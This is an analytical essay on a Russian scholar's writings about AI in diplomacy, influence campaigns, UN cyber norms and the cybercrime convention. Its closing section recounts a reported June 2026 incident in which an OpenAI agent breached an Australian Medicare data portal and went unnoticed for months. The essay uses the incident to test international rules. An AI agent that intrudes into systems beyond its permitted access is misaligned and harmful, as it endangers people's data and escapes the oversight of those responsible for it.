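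They warn that a model may rely on an unreliable source or invent facts when it lacks information, and that databases may leak. Because a model's results depend heavily on its training data, they recommend training diplomatic systems on material that the developers control. They also see a problem peculiar to diplomacy, where a grammatically perfect text can still breach protocol or ignore the state of relations between two countries. An expert therefore has to check everything the model produces.

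They conclude that AI is unlikely to replace diplomats, because technology only mediates between people and mistakes in diplomacy do too much harm. The argument about mistakes will weaken as models improve. The argument about human contact is more durable, and Shtrykova and Fedorov report a similar one from two Singaporean experts, Hemrajani and Tan. They credit the American-Chinese rapprochement of the 1970s largely to the personal sympathy between Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai, which no algorithm could have modelled. A shared fear of the Soviet Union surely helped too, but the leaders still had to decide whether to trust each other.

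Hemrajani and Tan also describe a use that section 3.1 omits. The UN mission in Libya used an AI platform called Remesh to hold online discussions with up to 1,000 people at a time. The platform worked in local Arabic dialects and on phones with slow connections, and helped the mission draw up a plan for the period after the conflict. Zinovieva and her co-authors think mainly of AI that prepares one side for talks, whereas Remesh helped mediators hear from people who would otherwise have had no place in the process.

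By November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special representative for investment and economic cooperation with foreign countries, was describing much the same practice as section 3.1. He told journalists that AI helps him prepare for negotiations, the state news agency Prime (2026) reported. A negotiator can load data into a model, ask what an agreement might look like, and then ask how to make the draft reflect Russia's position more fully and with better arguments. He said Russian models could help prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough", but added that people must always check the results. 24 Kanal (2026), a Ukrainian outlet, wrote that he was talking about a peace agreement with Ukraine, although he mentioned no particular talks in the remarks Prime quoted.

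Dmitriev goes a little further than section 3.1, which discusses files and scenarios more than treaty text. His second question to the model also shows a weakness of the method. It is easy to produce a draft that reflects Russia's position more and more fully, but a negotiator mainly needs to know what the other side will accept.

The risk of leaks is more serious. The Agency of Political News (2026), a Russian site, pointed out that it was unclear whether Dmitriev meant a Russian model, since he had recently described talking about Russia with Grok, the American model from Elon Musk's company. Nothing in these reports shows that he gave Grok a confidential draft. If a negotiator did so, Russia's aims and worries would pass through a foreign company's servers. In a 2026 interview, Alekseeva and Lebedeva (2026), in *Global politics in the context of digitalization*, list information leaks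 among the dangers of digital diplomacy and call confidentiality a condition of any diplomacy at all. (Marina Lebedeva is also Zinovieva's co-author on an earlier article about negotiations in the digital age.)

### Whose influence campaigns?

The most damaging objection to Zinovieva's account is in the report she edited. In section 2.1, she names the United States and NATO as the powers that treat digital space as a battlefield, says that Washington takes part in "cognitive wars", and presents Russia as the country working for peaceful development. But in the preceding chapter, Tsvetkova presents Russian influence campaigns against American society as a success that other states copied.

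According to Tsvetkova, Russia set the model for digital diplomacy between 2012 and 2018. It analysed open data on social-network users, grouped those with similar political views, and gave each group its own narrative. It learned to create "multiple voices" and set up pages that matched whatever a foreign society was arguing about. Bots pushed stories into the platforms' trending topics, where newspapers picked them up. Her main example is a set of pages about the problems of black Americans, with the hashtag #blacklivesmatter, which she says helped attract emotional reactions from 126 million Americans.

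The figure of 126 million does come from Facebook, but it is the company's estimate of how many people may have had at least one post from the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, in their news feeds over about two years. Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, gave it to a US Senate subcommittee on 31 October 2017. It covered the agency's pages on every subject. About 29 million people received the posts directly, and the rest through other users' likes, shares and comments. Stretch said this material made up roughly one in 23,000 items in the feed, so many of the 126 million probably scrolled past it. Tsvetkova's footnote cites a New York Times article of 2 October, four weeks before Stretch testified.

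She exaggerates elsewhere too, crediting the Russian broadcaster RT with more than 400 million YouTube subscribers in 2017, several times as many as the world's most popular channel had at the time. The campaign was therefore probably less effective than she believes. But the objection is mainly to her approval of the campaign, because she describes its pages as diplomacy even though they posed as the work of Americans.

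Russian scholars reply that the United States did this first. Zinovieva cites American use of "soft power" on social media during the Arab Spring, and Tsvetkova gives details. A State Department account relayed messages from Anonymous, a hacker group that was attacking government websites in Tunisia and Algeria. Another official account reposted appeals from the Libyan opposition. American officials held Twitter conferences with protesters, and Washington put an initial $5 million into opposition media and activist networks in the Middle East and North Africa.

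Much of this was interference by the standard Russia applies to others, and American officials would hardly have accepted a Russian ministry relaying hackers' messages during protests in Washington. But Tsvetkova overstates what it achieved. She says it contributed to a coup in Libya in 2012–2013, but Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, after months of civil war and NATO bombing. In Egypt, Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, called the government stable on the first day of the mass protests, which she would have been unlikely to do if the United States had been trying to bring it down.

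The State Department also mostly spoke under its own name, so Egyptians and Libyans could see who was addressing them and discount the message, while the Internet Research Agency's readers could not. The Russian complaint is fair about covert campaigns, where the Pentagon is a closer parallel to the agency. Tsvetkova recounts that specialists found false Facebook profiles that the US Defense Department had set up for its information operations, and that the department defended the profiles by pointing to Russia's and China's growing capabilities.

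It still does not justify treating only one side as the threat. Zinovieva comes closer to a balanced view in her article, where she lists Russia with the United States, China, Iran and European countries among the states that use data analysis to build information campaigns. Her wider argument, that platforms let foreign powers reach a population directly, would be stronger if she applied it to all these states. The 2016 campaign is one of the best examples she could have chosen.

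## The international rules Zinovieva wants

Zinovieva argues that governments should agree on rules for digital space and that the UN should make them binding. She proposes this as a remedy for both military escalation and information campaigns. She makes most of this argument in her cyberdiplomacy article, and she extended it to AI in an October 2024 commentary on the UN's Global Digital Compact.

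### The norm life cycle

The article uses a theory published in 1998 by the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who divide the development of an international norm into three stages. A norm emerges when "norm entrepreneurs" (governments, organisations or individual campaigners) argue for a new standard of behaviour. If they persuade enough states, the norm cascades, meaning that other governments adopt it because their peers are doing so and they do not want to look like outcasts. In the last stage, states internalise the norm and follow it without much debate, as they do with the immunity of ambassadors.

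Zinovieva first applies this to the idea of a free, borderless internet, which the United States promoted as a norm entrepreneur in the early 2010s. She argues that states have abandoned it in favour of digital sovereignty, and notes that in 2022 even a report by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said the American vision would probably never come true. A new cycle then began over rules for how states should behave online. She places these rules at the emergence stage and sees a binding UN document as an important step towards the cascade.

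"Abandoned" is too strong, because the 2022 Declaration for the Future of the Internet still upheld it. Zinovieva dismisses the signatories as less than a third of the UN's members, but Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely starts to spread rapidly before about a third of states accept it, so this is a respectable number by the theory she uses.

Practice has moved more in her direction. Ramich, Potemkina and Demina (2026), in *Competition of regulatory paradigms in the field of AI*, counted keywords in official documents on AI. Technological sovereignty does not appear in the EU texts they chose from 2018 and 2019, but it appears ten times in two EU plans from 2025. "Trustworthy" appears 127 times in the 2019 text and 12 times in the two plans. These are raw counts from documents of different lengths, so they are only a rough guide.

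Zinovieva contradicts herself on the second norm. She writes in her abstract that no internationally recognised norms govern states' use of digital tools in foreign policy and conflict, but in her conclusion that UN reports and resolutions already contain the main ones. She may mean that states have rules about attacks on networks but none about influence campaigns. That would be roughly true, but she doesn't draw that distinction.

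### What states have already agreed

Russia brought information security to the UN General Assembly in 1998. Groups of Governmental Experts (GGE), each with 15 to 25 member states, then did most of the detailed work. In 2015 one of these groups agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Under these norms, for example, a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack its computer emergency teams.

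In 2018 Russia secured a resolution creating the Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), which every UN member could join. Zinovieva writes that this resolution contains 11 norms and principles, and quotes several of them, beginning with sovereign equality. However, the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2018) lists 13 norms, compared with 11 in the 2015 report, and the principles she quotes are in the preamble.

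The difference has some political importance because the resolution rearranged what the experts had agreed. Their 2015 report said, in a passage on international law, that governments should substantiate accusations against other states. The resolution moved this into the list of norms, which suited a government that others often accused of hacking. Western states voted against the resolution, and the Assembly then approved an American one that set up another GGE. For two years the UN ran two sets of talks on the same subject.

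Both sets ended in agreement in 2021. The whole membership adopted the OEWG's report, which reaffirmed the norms, by consensus, so the cascade has formally happened, but states have not yet internalised the norms. Shitkov, Polyakova and Smirnov (2025), in *Формирование международного режима в области информационной безопасности*, point out that the head of US Cyber Command acknowledged offensive operations in support of Ukraine in 2022. Western governments blamed Russia for the attack that disabled Viasat satellite modems across Europe as the invasion began.

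States have accepted the norms but don't reliably follow them, so it is wrong to call the norms "emerging". A treaty alone would not make states follow them, and Finnemore and Sikkink do not require a treaty for a norm cascade.

Shitkov and his co-authors make the best case for precise, formal rules. They accept that voluntary norms shape what states expect of each other, but argue that mistakes in military affairs do too much harm for such norms to be enough. The argument is reasonable, though it comes from Zinovieva's own circle, as she was the academic adviser for Shitkov's 2026 doctoral dissertation.

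### From rival drafts to a permanent forum

By 2022 the dispute was about what should follow the OEWG. Russia wanted to keep the working group at the centre and move towards binding rules. France, with American support, proposed a Programme of Action, a permanent body to help states carry out the voluntary norms. According to Zinovieva's article, the General Assembly adopted resolutions for both that year. In 2023 the two sides submitted competing drafts, and the Assembly again passed both.

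According to Meyer (2026) in *Global Cyber Security*, the OEWG adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025 and created the UN's first permanent body on cybersecurity, the Global Mechanism. It holds a plenary each year and a review conference every five years. The Mechanism's two specialised groups are due to meet from 7 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

The body is permanent and concentrates on implementation, as France wanted, and it decides by consensus, as Russia wanted. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that Russia opened the first meeting in March 2026 by disputing how the UN secretariat had handled the nomination of the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador. Russia also insisted that the process be purely intergovernmental.

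At the July session, Russia again called for binding agreements and proposed cyber exercises for developing countries under UN auspices, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). NAIIS is a Russian association whose main task is to support state policy in this field.

The treaty is no closer, however. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, an EU-backed analysis, says the old dispute between voluntary and binding rules has moved into a permanent venue where any state can block a decision. Russia insisted on this consensus rule, which also allows the United States to block the Russian convention indefinitely.

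### The treaty Russia did get

Zinovieva's hope for a binding treaty has some basis, because Russia has already initiated one, the UN Convention against Cybercrime. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, about five years after agreeing to negotiate it, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. Estonia became the 78th signatory in June 2026, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI's *Эстония подписала Конвенцию ООН против киберпреступности* (2026). By October the total was 95, according to a Russian prosecution official in Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026).

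Signing the convention does not bind a state to much. The convention needs forty ratifications to enter into force, and in late September Vietnam was still urging governments to ratify (Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam, *Việt Nam kêu gọi các quốc gia thành viên LHQ đẩy nhanh*, 2026). Russia had not ratified it either. Meduza, an independent Russian outlet, reports in *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* that the government planned to send the text to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations. Russia had wanted the treaty to cover extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities", but the final text is about hacking and fraud.

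This suggests that states will sign a Russian-sponsored treaty once it no longer criminalises the expression of certain opinions. The success is awkward for Zinovieva because the treaty leaves out the psychological half of information security.

The missing half may return in an additional protocol. In August 2026 Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, called for one against terrorist uses of new technology, RAPSI reported. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol, and Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, regards it as another opening for Russia's "information control agenda".

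### Why states should be in charge

The convention Zinovieva prefers is the UN Convention on International Information Security, which Russia first proposed in 2011 and updated in 2021. In the cyberdiplomacy article, she recommends moving gradually from norms to law, based on the UN Charter and above all on the equality and sovereignty of states. She argues that because the norms are not legally binding, governments can choose the ones that suit them. She accuses the United States of doing this by making rules among its allies while using sanctions and pre-emptive cyber operations against its rivals. The complaint is fair, but Russia also chooses the forums that suit it, as its votes on autonomous weapons show.

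Her objection to rules written with companies and campaign groups is clearest in Zinovieva (2024), *What's Wrong with the Global Digital Compact?*, a commentary for the Russian International Affairs Council. The Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that the UN adopted in September 2024 as an annex to its Pact for the Future. Zinovieva thinks it gives business and civil society almost the same standing as governments. She argues that this favours the West because the biggest technology firms are Western and groups from poorer countries often need Western money to take part. She also wishes the Compact had addressed "digital neo-colonialism", the inequality her colleagues described in the 2023 report.

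The point about money is good. She also counts 35 uses of "gender" in the Pact and only four of "sovereignty", but this is less persuasive because a document can respect sovereignty without repeating the word.

She also presents Russia as close to the developing countries, but the vote weakens that claim. Russia proposed an amendment against UN intervention in states' internal affairs, and only six countries supported it. The Republic of the Congo, on behalf of the African states, moved to set the amendment aside, and 143 states voted for that motion. Zinovieva mistakenly writes that they voted for the Pact itself. She explains that poorer countries cared most about access to technology and did not want the whole Pact to fail. That is plausible, but it means they ranked sovereignty lower than she does.

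She also wants the UN to take over the supervision of the internet's central functions, again because the ICANN subsidiary in charge of them is subject to American law. The legal risk is real, but the best test so far doesn't support her fear. When Ukraine asked ICANN to disable Russia's national domains in 2022, ICANN refused, saying that it had to remain neutral. A UN body in which governments voted might have found it harder to refuse.

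### Rules for AI

The commentary is surprisingly favourable to the Compact on AI. Zinovieva supports its plans for an independent scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and calls the labelling of AI-generated content timely. Her main reservation is that the text doesn't recognise states as the "legitimate guarantors of security". The commentary doesn't mention military AI. The General Assembly later limited both the panel and the dialogue to civilian uses, so they cannot address the weapons she considers a matter of strategic stability.

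The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to RAPSI, Russia's delegation warned that AI lets many more people carry out cyberattacks and speeds up the search for weaknesses in software. The delegation also showed a digital model of Moscow that helps officials run the city. One member, Elina Sidorenko, who wrote the chapter on cryptocurrencies in Zinovieva's 2023 report, called on Russian experts and non-governmental organisations to develop their own position, which others might in time be ready to hear. Her appeal suggests that Russia also sees a use for non-state voices.

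López co-chairs this dialogue and also chairs the Global Mechanism, so the talks on AI and on network security could be brought together. The OEWG, the Global Mechanism's predecessor, had no mandate to deal with AI, but EU Cyber Direct expects the subject to take up part of the new body's agenda.

A treaty on military AI looks much further off. Pomozova and Litvak (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, write that no binding AI treaties exist because states fear that inspections would help their competitors. They overlook the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, but they are right about weapons because that convention leaves out national defence. Zinovieva complains in her article that nobody could check whether companies obeyed the Compact, but the convention she proposes has the same weakness.

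### Censorship, proof and the security services

The 2018 resolution shows how rules on content could license censorship. Its preamble affirms a right and duty of states to combat "the dissemination of false or distorted news" that could count as interference in their affairs, but under one of its norms, states should guarantee freedom of expression. A government can cite the preamble to justify blocking a foreign newspaper, although its critics can use the norm to object.

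Zinovieva replies that documents such as the Compact promote a Western interpretation of human rights, and that governments are responsible for security. Neither point helps citizens who need protection from their own government.

*Russia's securitised approach to AI sovereignty* (Ignatov and Kerimi, 2025) describes who exercises this sovereignty in Russia. It examines eight areas that a country needs for independence in AI, such as data, computing power and cybersecurity. The government already treated most of them as security matters or was moving that way. The Federal Security Service (FSB) and the communications regulator Roskomnadzor have strong influence beyond their basic duties. The leading AI companies are partly state-owned or have close ties to the state, and independent media report that the social network VK has handed over users' data after a phone call from the security services,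 without a court order.

The study maps institutions rather than following particular decisions, so it cannot show that the FSB prevails in every dispute. It dates from early 2025, when Russia had no significant law specifically on AI. But it is hard to dismiss as Western hostility, because Ignatov works at a Russian state academy, has written with Zinovieva on digital sovereignty in BRICS, and contributed to *Международное управление Интернетом* (2025), a book on internet governance that she edited. He and Kerimi cite her commentary on the Compact for the observation that Russia is moving control of technology from business to the state. She approves of that move, while they expect it to leave less room for independent developers.

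This weakens the case for rules on content, because in Russia the security services would have a large say in what counted as a threat. It doesn't refute the case for a treaty against attacks on hospitals or power stations, which would protect Russians and Australians alike.

Western governments often name a culprit after a cyberattack without publishing all their evidence, partly to protect their sources. Zinovieva calls this political attribution, and says that Russia wants legal attribution, with proof, so that states can trust each other more. Karasev also objects to accusations without evidence. But Zinovieva's article proposes no court or expert body to judge the proof, and without one a guilty government can reject any evidence as insufficient.

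### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported this in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Zinovieva does not discuss the case in her known writings, so the following test of her categories is this report's own.

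The intrusion fits none of the three threats in the Russian scheme. No state ordered it, which rules out the military-political threat, and nobody was spreading terror. Crime comes closest, since breaking into a government system is normally an offence. But the cybercrime convention requires intent, and nothing in the reported facts suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the agent to break in. Zinovieva's additional danger, the use of technological dominance for political ends, doesn't fit either, because it also implies intent.

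The norms of 2018 are little better. They hold a state responsible for wrongful acts attributable to it, and the fact that an attack came from its territory may not be enough to attribute the attack to it. OpenAI is a private American company, so the United States would not normally be responsible for the actions of the company's agent. States should not "knowingly" let others use their territory for wrongful acts, but there is no sign that the US government knew. They should also help to stop malicious activity when another state asks, and Australia could not ask about a breach it did not know of. The most relevant norm encourages responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities, but it addresses governments, sets no deadline and does not mention incidents.

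An Australian official who had found the intrusion in July would have struggled to tell whether a wayward AI agent or a foreign spy was responsible. If the agent had belonged to a Chinese company, the Australian government might well have suspected the Chinese government. AI could cause an international crisis this way without any hostile intent, and the scenario is more concrete than any Zinovieva describes.

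A useful rule would require AI companies to notify an affected government within days. Zinovieva is right that only states can impose this requirement, and a treaty could commit them to do so. But the people who know what an AI agent did and how soon anyone could have noticed work for the AI companies, and she would rather keep those companies at a distance from the negotiations.
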